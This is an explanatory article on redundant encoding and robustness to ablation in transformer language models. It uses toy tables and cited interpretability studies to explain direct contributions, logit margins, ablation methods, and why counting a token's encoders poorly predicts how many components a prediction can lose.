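# Redundant encoding and robustness to ablation in neural networks

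## Components, tokens and what it means to remove a component

A neural network encodes information redundantly when several of its parts carry the same information. In a language model, that information is often a token (a word or piece of a word), and the parts are the many small units whose outputs add up to the model's next prediction. Robustness to ablation is a separate property. A prediction is robust if the network still makes it after an experimenter disables some of those parts.

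Some researchers expect redundant encoding to make a network robust to ablation, since the output should survive the loss of some components if many encode the token. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, a review of experiments that switch off parts of language models, write that redundancy "provides robustness", allowing models to maintain performance when individual components fail. *Redundancy as a Structural Information Principle for Learning and Generalization* (2025) likewise treats redundancy as an intrinsic property of learned representations that contributes to robustness, citing work in which random samples of a layer's neurons performed almost as well as the whole layer.

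The evidence for both statements is mostly about average performance on a task. An average can stay level while individual predictions change, and removing a random component may affect a network quite differently from removing its largest contributor. Kadem and Zheng note that if two components do the same job, removing either one has a small effect, but removing both has a large one. So whether a prediction survives the loss of some components depends at least on which ones are removed and how many. Saying more than that requires knowing how the components combine.

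### The residual stream

Most experiments on this question use transformers, the design behind most current language models. For each position in a text, a transformer keeps a list of numbers (768 of them in GPT-2 small, a much-studied model that OpenAI released in 2019). The list starts as the embedding of the token at that position, a vector the model learned for that token. Each layer computes something from the list and adds the result back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, 2021) describe this running total, called the residual stream, as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all previous layers. Whatever a layer adds stays in the list unless a later layer cancels it by adding the opposite.

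A layer has two sorts of machinery. Attention heads fetch information from the current and earlier positions in the text. Usual descriptions of the transformer join the heads' outputs together before a final multiplication, but Elhage and colleagues show that this is equivalent to letting each head add its own output to the stream independently. The feed-forward block works on one position at a time. It consists of units, and each unit multiplies a fixed vector by a number, its activation, which depends on what the unit has just read. If $w_u$ is the vector that component $u$ adds at the position of interest, the stream after the last layer is

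$$x = x_0 + \sum_u w_u ,$$

where $x_0$ is the embedding. A component is one term in this sum.

Researchers choose how finely to divide the sum into components, and this choice changes every count, so a claim that fifty components encode a token means little without knowing what counts as a component. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) studies five models with two to four billion parameters. Each model has between 234 and 1,188 components if every attention head and every whole feed-forward block counts as one, and between 229,376 and 350,208 if individual feed-forward neurons are counted instead. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) divides feed-forward blocks into units and attention heads into channels, because a channel, like a feed-forward unit, is a single number multiplying a fixed vector. On the GPT-2 small architecture, this gives 12 × 3,072 feed-forward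 units and 12 × 12 × 64 attention channels, for a total of 46,080 components.

### Logits, direct contributions and the margin

To get from the stream to a prediction, the model multiplies the final vector by the unembedding matrix, which holds one vector $U_t$ for every token $t$ in the vocabulary. The result is a score for each token, its logit. A further function, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. The softmax keeps the order of the scores, so the most probable token is always the one with the largest logit, and "the prediction" below means that token. (A deployed model may draw at random from the probabilities and print something else.)

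Suppose a toy network receives the prompt "The capital of France is". Its stream has only two numbers, and three components, A, B and C, add to it in that order. The unembedding vectors are (2, 1) for "Paris", (1, 1) for "Lyon" and (0, 1) for "Rome".

| Term | Adds to the stream | Paris | Lyon | Rome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1, 1) | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| A | (2, 0) | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| B | (1, 1) | 3 | 2 | 1 |
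| C | (−1, 1) | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Sum | (3, 3) | 9 | 6 | 3 |

The toy network gives "Paris" a logit of 9, which the softmax turns into a probability of about 95 percent if these three are the only tokens.

Each entry in the body of the table is a direct contribution, the signed amount that a term's own output adds to a token's logit. A's direct contribution to "Paris" is 4 and C's is −1. The columns add up because the unembedding is linear, which means that scoring the summed outputs gives the same result as scoring each output separately and adding the scores. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives the same decomposition for a full transformer, with one term for each attention head, one for each feed-forward block and one for the embedding.

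Real models add a complication. Before the unembedding they rescale the stream, dividing it by a measure of its own size, and that size depends on all the components at once. The contributions then add up only if one treats the divisor as a constant, fixed at the value it had when the model ran. Leaving aside some learned scaling factors, the contribution of component $u$ to token $t$ becomes

$$\kappa_u(t) = \frac{\langle w_u, U_t \rangle}{\rho} ,$$

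with $\rho$ the fixed divisor. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) makes this approximation explicitly, and the error can be small. In one case in *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026), the contributions summed to 0.04 more than the true figure of 4.31 logits. This is a check on the arithmetic for a network that nobody has touched. It is no guide to what happens once a component is gone, since the divisor then changes too.

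The 4.31 in that example is a margin, the difference between two tokens' logits. From here on, the margin is the predicted token's logit minus its strongest rival's, so in the toy network it is 9 − 6 = 3. The prediction flips when the margin falls below zero. A component's contribution to the margin can differ greatly from its contribution to the logit. B adds 3 to "Paris" but also adds 2 to "Lyon", so it adds only 1 to the margin. Oskin has another reason to measure damage by the margin. Removing components usually shrinks the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number and logits across the whole vocabulary can rise together. Subtracting one logit from another cancels any rise they share.

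### Three ways to remove a component

An ablation replaces a component's output with something else and lets the rest of the network run. The obvious replacement is zero. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) does this by multiplying each component's output by a gate of 1 or 0 before it reaches the stream. A second option is the component's mean output over a sample of inputs. A third is resampling, which uses the component's output from a run on a different input.

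In the toy network, suppose A adds (1, 0) on average and (−2, 1) on the prompt "The capital of Italy is". If B and C still add exactly what they added before, the three ablations of A have the following results.

| Replacement for A's output | Final stream | Paris | Lyon | Rome | Margin of "Paris" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (intact) | (3, 3) | 9 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Zero: (0, 0) | (1, 3) | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
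| Mean: (1, 0) | (2, 3) | 7 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Resampled: (−2, 1) | (−1, 4) | 2 | 3 | 4 | −2 |

The prediction survives two of the ablations and fails the third, in which the strongest rival is no longer "Lyon".

None of the three replacement values is the natural choice. Li and Subramani call zero arbitrary, since there is no reason to expect a component's neutral state to be zero. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) adds that zeroing can push a model well outside its normal range of states, so some of the damage may come from later layers receiving unusual input. The mean and the resampled value keep the model closer to its normal states, but they remove only what varies across the chosen inputs, so a component that does the same grammatical work on every prompt continues to do it. The mean can also retain information about a single prompt. *Optimal ablation for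 interpretability* (2024) notes that if one prompt in the sample is longer than all the others, the mean at its last position is that prompt's own value.

The choice of replacement value matters less when the experimenter removes a set of components than when the experimenter keeps that set and replaces everything else. When Oskin removed the components that his method had identified as important, the prediction changed in 81 percent of cases under zeroing, 74 percent under the mean and 75 percent under resampling. Li and Subramani similarly found that the losses of accuracy under zero and mean ablation had a correlation of 0.97 for circuits of heads and feed-forward blocks. When Oskin instead kept the important components and replaced the rest, the prediction survived in 33 percent of cases with zeros, 5 percent with means and 3 percent with resampled values. Zeroing the rest of the network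 also removes whatever was suppressing the predicted token, which makes the kept set look better than it is. A success rate from a keep-only test is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which replacement was used.

Experiments also differ in the token positions at which they intervene. The gates in *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* act at every position in the text, whereas Oskin removes components only at the position where the model makes its prediction. The first is a much larger intervention, even if both target the same components.

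Whatever the replacement, an ablation does more than subtract a row from the table, because it also changes the stream that later components read and so may change what they add. Suppose B adds its (1, 1) only when A's output is in the stream. Zeroing A then removes B's contribution too, so the final stream is (0, 2) and all three cities tie at 2, although the table of direct contributions would have predicted a fairly clear win for "Paris". B could just as well add more than before. For this reason, *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) uses summed contributions to rank attention heads but does not assume that they break down the true effect of an intervention.

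### Three questions about one prediction

The inference from redundancy to robustness uses the number of components that encode the token to draw a conclusion about how many components the prediction cannot lose. The first number describes the intact network and depends on what "encode" means. A component may count as encoding the token if an observer can decode the token from its activity, or if its output promotes the token. The second number describes what happens when components are removed. A third number, how many components are enough to produce the prediction, is found by keeping a set of components and ablating the rest.

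Work on circuits, the small subsets of a network that researchers hold responsible for a behaviour, distinguishes necessity from sufficiency. To measure necessity, Li and Subramani compare the accuracy lost when they remove a circuit with the accuracy lost when they remove a random set of the same size and mix of component types. They need this control because removing almost any component reduces a network's capacity. In one of their six tasks, evaluating true-or-false expressions, largely the same heads and blocks ranked as important from one expression to the next, yet removing them did little more harm than removing the random set. Counting how often components rank as important in the intact network is therefore no substitute for removing them.

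In a model that Oskin trained on the architecture of GPT-2 small (124 million parameters in the released version), a median of 53 components carry ninety percent of the net contribution to the predicted token, and a median of 8 are enough to produce it. When the top contributors are removed together, starting with the largest, a median of 13 must be removed before the prediction changes. This does not mean that each of the 13 is indispensable alone.

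The number of encoders alone does not determine whether a prediction survives the loss of one. In the toy network, three terms promote "Paris": the embedding, A and B. If we zero A and leave B and C unchanged, "Paris" still wins by 1. Now suppose the network has one more component, which adds (−2, 4) to the stream and so contributes nothing to "Paris", 2 to "Lyon" and 4 to "Rome". The same three terms promote "Paris" by the same amounts, and the intact network still predicts it, with 9 against 8 for "Lyon" and 7 for "Rome". But if we zero A and leave the other components unchanged, "Paris" drops to 5, behind "Lyon" at 6 and "Rome" at 7.

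## Counting the components that encode a token

In the toy network, you can count the terms that promote "Paris" by looking down a column. Counting in a trained network requires a rule, and the rules in current use can give counts that differ by a factor of more than 400 for the same prediction in the same model.

Large counts are easy to find. Oskin (2026), in *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, describes a concept that occupied 562 units until an extra training penalty reduced it to one. He also describes a token's attribution in an ordinary transformer as split into about a thousand small pieces. Whether such counts are evidence of many spare copies depends on what was counted.

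### Reading the output weights

The simplest method uses only a component's weights. Multiplying a feed-forward unit's write column, a fixed vector, by the unembedding matrix gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and the highest scores show which tokens the unit would promote if it fired. Researchers call this the logit lens, because it treats an internal vector as if it were the model's final state. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (2022) applied it to GPT-2 and a second model, and had graduate students look for common themes in each unit's thirty top-scoring tokens. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) still includes such lists, for a neuron's input weights, in a baseline method for describing what the neuron does.

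Researchers can turn the rankings into a count by choosing a cutoff, such as the top hundred tokens, and counting the components that rank the token above it. Some components will pass by chance. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so if the rankings were random, any given token would be in the top hundred for about 92 of the 46,080 components. The actual rate of chance passes can be much higher, because some tokens score well against almost any vector. Oskin measured rates from 0.5% to 13%, depending on the model.

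The count does not depend on the activation, so it is the same for "Paris" whether the prompt is about France or plumbing. This omission is serious because in Oskin's baseline model, which has the GPT-2 small architecture, differences in activation accounted for 52 percent of the variance in what components contributed to predictions. The weights do carry some information. On average, the tokens that a component helped to predict were at the 86th percentile of its write column's ranking, but that only narrows the choice to about a seventh of the vocabulary.

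An activation can also be negative, which reverses the ranking. In two models with gated feed-forward blocks, a common design in which a unit's output can take either sign, Oskin found that 47 and 48 percent of the components carrying a prediction had negative activations. A unit with "Paris" at the top of its list may therefore be lowering the score for "Paris".

Other units lower a token's score but still respond to it. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) describes late-layer neurons that suppress a set of tokens, such as years, and fire far more often when the next token belongs to that set. An observer could use such a neuron's activity to predict that a year is coming, so in one sense the neuron encodes years even though it suppresses them.

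Large output weights are also an unreliable guide. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) examined a transformer trained to distinguish two classes of elliptic curves. Of 512 neurons, the ten with the largest weights on the answer were all outside the hundred that best separated the classes, and the top five by weight were collectively irrelevant to the task.

### Adding up direct contributions

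Including the activation gives the component's direct contribution. Oskin's formula for it includes the learned scaling factors that the earlier version left aside:

$$\kappa_u(t) = a_u \left\langle c_u , \; \frac{\gamma \odot (U_t - \bar U)}{\rho} \right\rangle ,$$

where $a_u$ is the activation, $c_u$ the write column (so $a_u c_u$ is the earlier $w_u$), $\gamma$ the vector of scaling factors and $\rho$ the same fixed divisor as before. The symbol $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Subtracting the average unembedding vector $\bar U$ measures each token against the average token. It shifts every logit by the same amount and so leaves their order alone.

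*ACE* (2025) proves the same additivity for any set of active feed-forward neurons, leaving out the final normalization. The proof treats each activation as given, so it does not cover changes that removing some neurons causes in the others.

The net contribution, $N$, is the sum of $\kappa_u$ over all feed-forward units and attention channels, excluding the embedding's own share. To count the components behind a prediction, one ranks them from the largest contribution down and adds their contributions until the running sum reaches ninety percent of a total. If that total is $N$, the components added are the carrying set, and their number is $n_{90}$. The total can also be the sum of only the positive contributions or the sum of the absolute values of all contributions. For the latter, the ranking also uses absolute values.

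To see how much the choice matters, suppose three components contribute 5, 3 and 2 to a token, twenty more contribute 0.5 each, and another twenty contribute −0.5 each.

| Total used | Its value | Ninety percent of it | Components needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net | 10 | 9 | 3 |
| Positive only | 20 | 18 | 19 |
| Absolute | 30 | 27 | 37 |

The twenty small promoters and twenty small opponents cancel, so a count based on the net total excludes them, but a count based on the absolute total has to include most of them before the sum reaches 27.

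Real models have far more cancellation. Over 115 predictions by his baseline model, Oskin found a median of 53 components under the net total, 11,974 under the positive total and 23,971 under the absolute total. The last two counts are about a quarter and a half of the network's components, respectively. The opposing mass, the sum of all contributions against the predicted token, had a median of twenty times the net contribution in this model and seven times across the eighteen models he studied.

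At a ratio of twenty, a net contribution of 10 logits is about 210 logits of support minus 200 of opposition. The carrying set supplies roughly 9 of those 210, or about 4 percent. It "carries ninety percent" of the net contribution only because the contributions of all the other components nearly sum to zero in the intact network, and they may not keep cancelling if the network is changed.

The gap between the totals appears in all twelve models that Oskin took from other developers. Half of them are shown below.

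| Model | Parameters | Net count ($n_{90}$) | Absolute count |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 125 million | 31 | 3,291 |
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 81 | 21,390 |
| Gemma-3 | 1 billion | 208 | 66,695 |
| Llama-3.2 | 3 billion | 162 | 122,212 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 191 | 210,394 |
| Mistral | 7 billion | 330 | 194,783 |

Across the twelve models, the net count ranges from 31 to 330. It grows much more slowly than model size, and unevenly. Llama-3.2, for example, needs fewer components than a Gemma model a third of its size. OPT has by far the least cancellation and is the only one of the twelve whose units use ReLU, a function that outputs zero for every negative input. A ReLU model that Oskin trained himself behaved similarly.

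The net count is fairly insensitive to the ninety percent threshold. Lowering the threshold to eighty percent reduces the count by about a fifth, and raising it to ninety-nine percent increases the count by about as much. The count varies more between training runs. Baseline runs that differed only in random seed had medians between 45 and 107.

A net total can also fail outright when it is close to zero. In one training run, four attention channels wrote almost the same very large vector at every position, and a test on that run gave a net count of one or two. After Oskin subtracted each component's average output, the count rose to 94. He also cites Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), who trace credit backwards through several layers and found that dividing by a signed total at every step made their ranking no better than chance. Oskin's own count divides only once, so errors don't compound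 across steps, but the denominator can still be too small.

### What the opposing mass consists of

Ignoring the mass that pushes a token down would leave out half of the competition between tokens if that mass came from components that favour a rival. Oskin tested this with pairs of positions that share their last four tokens but lead to different confident predictions. He took the token that won at one position and measured the ratio of the mass pushing it down to the mass pushing it up at the other position, where it lost. The ratio was 0.96 in the baseline, compared with 0.97 for another plausible candidate and 1.02 for a random token from the vocabulary. Relative to its support, the losing token was therefore opposed no more strongly than a random one.

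About three quarters of the mass, on both the supporting and the opposing side, does not depend on the prompt either. It came from each component's average output over many positions. Oskin concludes that the cancelling mass is mostly a by-product of moving information between layers and keeping the stream organized, but his comparison supports the weaker claim that the mass is not aimed at particular tokens. Both claims undermine the larger counts as evidence of redundancy. Many of the 11,974 components in the positive count push towards the token more or less regardless of the text, so it would be odd to call them copies of the answer.

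Some opposition depends on context. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studied prompts that tell a model not to use a certain word. Attention in layers 25 to 27 pushed against the forbidden word more strongly with that instruction than without it, while the feed-forward blocks pushed towards the word in every late layer. These are the net contributions of whole blocks, after any cancellation among individual units. The result is compatible with Oskin's, since he sampled ordinary text without such instructions, but it is a reason not to dismiss all negative contributions as routine.

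### How loosely a component names its token

Most components promote a family of tokens, such as first names or units of measurement, so even the 53 members of the carrying set are not copies of the answer. Only about one in a thousand promotes a single token. Oskin checked where the predicted token ranks among the tokens that each contributing component promotes. Weighted by size, two thirds of the contribution came from components with the predicted token in their top hundred, and 93 percent from components with it in their top thousand.

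He also measured the cosine between each component's output and the direction that would raise the predicted token. The cosine is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. A typical member of the set scored 0.07, the strongest contributors 0.156, and their sum 0.45. The same vectors scored about zero against the token of a different prediction, so an alignment of 0.07 is weak but not noise.

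The geometry explains how such poor individual aim can give a clear result. Take $n$ vectors of equal length, each with cosine $c$ to the target and otherwise unrelated to one another. The cosine of their sum with the target is

$$\frac{\sqrt{n}\, c}{\sqrt{1 + (n-1)c^2}} .$$

With $c = 0.07$ and $n = 53$ this comes to 0.45. The parts of the vectors that point away from the target mostly cancel, while the small shared part accumulates. The exact match with the measured value is partly coincidental, since real contributions are unequal and Oskin found that the largest ones account for most of the effect. But the formula shows why the word "encode" is misleading. Each component contributes only slightly in the target's direction, and the model's choice of token depends on the sum, unlike backup copies of a file, which each contain the whole file.

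### Units, channels and heads

All of these counts treat an attention head as 64 separate channels. When Oskin counted each head as one component instead, the baseline's median fell from 53 to 24 and attention's share of the carrying set rose from 27 to 45 percent, although the network and its predictions were unchanged. Grouping the channels sums their contributions before counting, so many small entries become a few larger ones, and opposing contributions within a head cancel and no longer appear in the count.

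Dividing more finely has the reverse effect. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) measured cancellation in a small image classifier by dividing a neuron's gross contribution (the sum of the absolute values of its effects) by its net contribution. Splitting each neuron's effect among the 16,384 paths that lead through two further layers, rather than among its 128 outgoing connections, made this ratio about three times as large.

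Counts from different studies are therefore hard to compare. Oskin lists several: Wang and colleagues found 26 attention heads for a task in which the model must name the correct one of two people, Marks and colleagues reported about 1,500 raw neurons in one of their analyses, and Arora and colleagues found that about 100 feed-forward neurons were enough to control whether a verb agrees with its subject. These figures differ in the type of component counted, the task and the standard of success. Most also describe a behaviour across many prompts, whereas $n_{90}$ describes one prediction. This distinction matters because components change roles between predictions. Over 1.5 million predictions, 86 percent of the baseline's components were in the carrying set at least once.

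### Limits of the accounting

The three totals come from one preprint with a single author. Oskin used only cases in which the model gave its top token a probability of at least 0.3. The count falls as the model's confidence rises, so less certain predictions would have larger carrying sets. He also left out models that run attention and the feed-forward block in parallel, such as the Pythia family.

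His formula counts only direct contributions, so a component that works by changing what later components do gets no credit for that effect. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) also ranked neurons by direct contribution. It notes that scores for total effect are biased too, because they can credit both an early neuron and the later neuron through which it acts. In that work, the two scores led to the same conclusion about how concentrated the circuit was, but they may not agree elsewhere.

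Direct credit also favours late layers, whose outputs align more directly with the unembedding. In the baseline, the later half of the network received about twice as much credit as the earlier half. Yet when Oskin removed the top 16 components from one half at a time, the prediction changed in 32 percent of cases for the later half and 29 percent for the earlier half.

### What no count contains

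Even with agreement on the components, the total and the formula, the count would describe only one token, while a prediction depends on how that token's score compares with those of other tokens. A token can therefore have dozens of encoders and still lose. In Oskin's paired positions, the median carrying set in the baseline had 74 components for the winning token and 39 for the token that lost at the same position.

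The count also does not reflect how unequal the contributions are. If the three leading contributions in the small example above were 7.8, 1.1 and 1.1 instead of 5, 3 and 2, the counts would still be 3, 19 and 37, but the largest component would supply 78 percent of the net contribution instead of 50 percent.

The number is also obtained without removing any components. In one of Oskin's worked cases, a sentence about Brexit ends "is looking more and more", and the model continues with "likely". The carrying set has 56 members, including a unit in layer 7 that fires on past-tense verbs and promotes word endings such as "es" and "ing". "Likely" is below 3,000th place in that unit's ranking, yet removing the unit changes the prediction. A count based on output weights would have left it out, while the count of 56 includes it without distinguishing it from the others.

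## The margin sets how much support a prediction can lose

Removing the unit that fires on past-tense verbs changed the prediction "likely" because it reduced the support for "likely", relative to a rival, by more than its lead over that rival. Whichever components the experimenter removes, a prediction flips only when this loss exceeds the lead. The number of encoders does not appear in this condition.

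### When a removal flips the prediction

Let $p$ be the predicted token and $r$ a rival. The contribution of component $u$ to the margin is the difference between its direct contributions to the two tokens:

$$g_u = \kappa_u(p) - \kappa_u(r) .$$

Each logit is a sum of direct contributions, so the margin is a sum of these differences,

$$m = g_0 + \sum_u g_u ,$$

where $g_0$ is the embedding's share. Now suppose an experimenter zeroes the components in a set $S$, and every other component adds exactly what it added before. The terms for $S$ drop out of the sum, which leaves a margin of

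$$m_S = m - \sum_{u \in S} g_u .$$

The rival overtakes the predicted token when $m_S$ is negative, or in other words when

$$\sum_{u \in S} g_u > m .$$

In the toy network, the margin of "Paris" over "Lyon" is 3. The embedding adds 1, A adds 2, B adds 1 and C subtracts 1. Zeroing A leaves a margin of 1, and zeroing both A and B leaves a tie. Zeroing C, which supports "Lyon", increases the margin to 4.

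The condition has to be checked for every rival, since the strongest rival before a removal may not be the strongest afterwards. If the experimenter replaces a component's output with a mean or resampled value instead of zero, the loss is the component's old contribution minus its new one. Resampling A in the toy network changed its contribution to the margin over "Rome" from 4 to −4. The loss of 8 exceeded the margin of 6, so "Rome" won by 2.

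The final normalization does not upset the condition. Removing components changes the divisor from $\rho$ to some other positive number $\rho_S$, which multiplies the margin by $\rho / \rho_S$. The margin may grow or shrink as a result, but it cannot change sign. (Some models, including the released GPT-2, add a learned constant after the division, which makes the condition slightly inexact.)

The assumption that the other components stay the same is much less safe. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves the inequality under that assumption for a two-way decision that depends on the sign of a score. The score is a linear function of the stream, and each component adds an amount to it. Deleting a set of components reverses a decision if and only if the deleted amounts add up to more than the margin. The published version splits the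 deleted amount into two parts because it compares pairs of inputs, but recombining them gives this condition. The proof confirms that the inequality follows from additivity, but it cannot show that trained networks are additive when someone removes a component.

Khemais also works out the error for one case in which they are not. A feed-forward block reads the stream after the attention heads in its own layer have written to it, so removing a head changes what the block adds. In the last layer, the true score after removing a head equals the predicted score plus the effect of this change. Removing only the feed-forward block there causes no such error, since no later block changes in response.

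In 39 ablations of five small transformers that had learned an artificial lookup task, the additive model predicted the damaged network's answer less often when the error was larger (rank correlation −0.83). A cutoff that seemed to separate good predictions from bad ones in the first 14 ablations failed on the other 25. The inequality is a sound starting point, but no one yet knows how small the error must be to rely on it safely.

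### Fifty encoders and four encoders

The following two predictions show that the number of encoders is a poor guide to how much support a prediction can lose. All amounts are contributions to the margin, and the encoders within each prediction contribute equally.

| | Fifty encoders | Four encoders |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution of each | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Total support | 10 | 4 |
| Opposing mass | 9 | 0.5 |
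| Margin | 1 | 3.5 |
| Losses needed for a flip | 6 | 4 |
| Share of the encoders | 12% | 100% |

With fifty encoders, losing five brings the margin to zero and losing six makes it −0.2. With four encoders, losing three still leaves a margin of 0.5, so the prediction fails only when all four are lost.

In absolute terms, the prediction with fifty encoders can lose more components, five compared with three, but this tolerance comes from the ratio of the margin to the size of each contribution. If the margin is $m$ and every encoder contributes $g$, the smallest number of losses that flips the prediction is $m/g$ rounded down, plus one. If the opposing mass rises from 9 to 9.7, the margin falls to 0.3, and two losses are enough even though all fifty encoders contribute as much as before. Extra encoders help only to the extent that they increase the margin. With a hundred encoders and an opposing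 mass of 19, the margin is again 1, and six losses still flip the prediction.

The margin also determines the ratio of the predicted token's probability to its rival's, which is $e^m$ under the softmax. A margin of 1 makes the predicted token 2.7 times as probable as its rival, and a margin of 3.5 makes it 33 times as probable. The top token's probability alone is less informative because the margin also depends on the rival's probability. A token with a probability of 0.30 leads by only 0.18 logits if its rival has 0.25.

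### How far the winner leads in practice

When a model's net contribution to the winning token is large, its contribution to the alternatives may be nearly as large. Oskin measured this on his paired positions by comparing the winning token at each position with the token that won at the other. Depending on the model, the losing token received 0.63 to 0.84 times the winner's net contribution. A competitor drawn from the model's fifty most probable tokens received 0.43 to 0.79 times as much as the winner, and a random token received none.

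If the winner's net contribution is 10, the loser's is therefore between 6.3 and 8.4, and the components give the winner a lead of 1.6 to 3.7. Removing 16 to 37 percent of the winner's support would be enough to flip the prediction, provided the removal took nothing from the loser.

The proviso matters because some components promote both tokens. Oskin reports an overlap between the winner's and the loser's sixteen strongest promoters that amounts to about four shared components in some models and eight in others. A shared promoter counts fully as an encoder of the winner, but it adds to the margin only the difference between its contributions to the two tokens. If it promotes the loser more strongly, removing it widens the margin.

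Components that push the rival down increase the margin without promoting the winner, so a count of the winner's promoters leaves them out. When Oskin removed eight components that pushed against the losing token, that token became the prediction in 8 to 26 percent of pairs. Removing eight of the winner's promoters changed the prediction in 30 to 72 percent. Even so, the losing token's net contribution was positive in at least 95 percent of pairs. It lost because the winner's was larger, by a median of three to five logits.

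### Finding the required set

The inequality shows how much support a prediction can lose. To convert that amount into a number of components, Oskin ranks the components in the carrying set by their direct contribution to the predicted token. He removes the top component at the position of the prediction and reruns the model, then does the same with the top two, then the top three, and stops when the model predicts a different token. The components removed in the last step form the required set.

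In his baseline model, the median required set has 13 members, about a quarter of the carrying set. He also trained five variants that differ mainly in the function inside their feed-forward units. Their median required sets have 3 to 5 members, or 11 to 17 percent of the carrying set. The table shows the baseline and three of the variants.

| Function in the feed-forward units | Carrying set | Required set | Predictions for which the search succeeds |
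|---|---|---|---|
| GELU (baseline) | 53 | 13 | 73% |
| Sigmoid | 35 | 4 | 99% |
| Softplus | 36 | 5 | 87% |
| ReLU | 30 | 5 | 86% |

The sigmoid and softplus models have carrying sets of nearly the same size, but the search finds a removal that flips the prediction in almost all cases for the sigmoid model and in about seven in eight for the softplus model.

A binary search over the ranking would be faster, but it works only if a broken prediction stays broken as more components are removed. For 11 to 28 percent of predictions, depending on the model, a larger removal restored a prediction that a smaller one had broken. This is consistent with the inequality. Components are ranked only by their contribution to the predicted token, so the next one in the ranking may contribute more to the rival than to the predicted token, and removing it then increases the margin. Changes in the remaining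 components can also increase the margin.

Khemais found a reversal of this kind in a small network that had to answer the same questions in two formats. Removing one attention head made the network give a particular wrong answer to 93 percent of the questions in one format. Also removing the feed-forward block in the same layer restored accuracy in that format to 99.7 percent, but the network then failed almost completely in the other format.

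Oskin's search gives an upper bound on the size of the smallest set of components whose removal flips a prediction. It tests only sets that start at the top of one ranking, so it may miss a smaller set that also flips the prediction. For example, a prediction might have a margin of 1 and these three leading components.

| Component | Adds to the predicted token | Adds to the rival | Adds to the margin |
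|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Y | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Z | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |

The search removes X and then Y with no effect on the margin, then removes Z and returns all three as the required set, although removing Z alone would have been enough. If the other components stayed fixed, ranking by $g_u$ would always find the smallest set for a given rival, because removing the largest contributions first eliminates the margin in the fewest steps. In a real network, this ranking could also miss a smaller set, because direct contributions don't include effects on later components.

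The search finds nothing for 27 percent of the baseline's predictions, which means the model gives the same answer even after losing its whole carrying set at that position. The removal may have taken as much support from the rivals, or the remaining components may have made up part of the loss. Sometimes the embedding alone is enough to produce the answer. Oskin zeroed every component at the position in another sample of 150 predictions, and the model still produced the same token in 12 percent of cases.

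The median of 13 covers only the predictions that the search could break, so it understates what a typical prediction can lose. When Oskin removed fixed numbers of top contributors instead, the median prediction in the baseline changed when 32 were removed, which is a better figure for a typical confident prediction.

### Why the predicted token's own logit is misleading

Because the divisor changes, the predicted token's own logit is an unreliable measure of damage. Suppose the predicted token has a logit of 20 and a rival has 18. A removal subtracts 4 from the first and 1 from the second, leaving 16 and 17, but it also shrinks the stream, so the model divides by a number that is a fifth smaller. The final logits are 20 and 21.25, so the model now predicts the rival even though the original token's logit has not changed.

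The logit and the margin can differ on whether a removal helped or harmed the prediction, and how often they do depends on the model. In the baseline, Oskin found that they differed in 3 percent of cases at a typical removal size and 17 percent at the worst size. In models from other developers, they differed in up to 45 percent of cases. In GPT-2, removing a token's strongest supporters even appeared to help it when measured by the raw logit.

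Margin sizes before and after a large removal are not strictly comparable either, because the new divisor rescales the margin. In the example, it turns a difference of −1 into a margin of −1.25.

Ranking components by the absolute size of their contributions includes some that strongly lower the predicted token's logit, and removing those can raise it. Oskin measured the ratio of the fall in the predicted token's logit to the average change across the rest of the vocabulary. When he removed the top 16 components, the ratio was 5.1 for a ranking that kept the sign and 2.9 for one that ignored it. An experiment that uses the absolute ranking may therefore make a prediction look more robust than it is, because some of the removals raise the predicted token's logit.

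### Large losses with no change in the answer

A test that records only right and wrong answers can miss most of the damage. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, removed attention heads from the open language models Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, which uses about one billion of its seven billion parameters for each token. In one task, the model had to complete a sentence about something that lasted from, for example, the year 1432 to the year 14. Any two-digit completion above 32 counted as correct. All three models were right on 99.6 percent of the 500 prompts.

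For each model, Xu picked the five heads that attended most selectively from the end of the prompt to the last two digits of the starting year, and replaced their outputs with averages. Pythia's rate of correct answers fell by 68.6 percentage points, and OLMo's by 0.6. But the removal clearly affected OLMo, since the average logit of the later years minus that of the earlier years dropped by 1.98, from about 5.0.

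Xu suggests that OLMo spreads this ability across redundant parts, so that losing the main heads weakens it without disabling it. A simpler possible explanation, which doesn't require redundancy, is that OLMo's margin was larger than the loss, since a lead of 5 that loses 2 is still a lead of 3. Pythia's average lead was similar before ablation, at 4.3, so its collapse suggests that the five heads supplied much more of its lead, though an average over many years isn't enough to confirm this.

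The measures in this experiment also differ from the margin. The logit difference compares two averages, whereas the margin compares the top token with its strongest rival. A model that switched from one acceptable year to another would have changed its prediction without losing accuracy. The experiment therefore shows that a model can still give an acceptable answer after a large loss of support, which is a weaker result than showing that it keeps the same top token.

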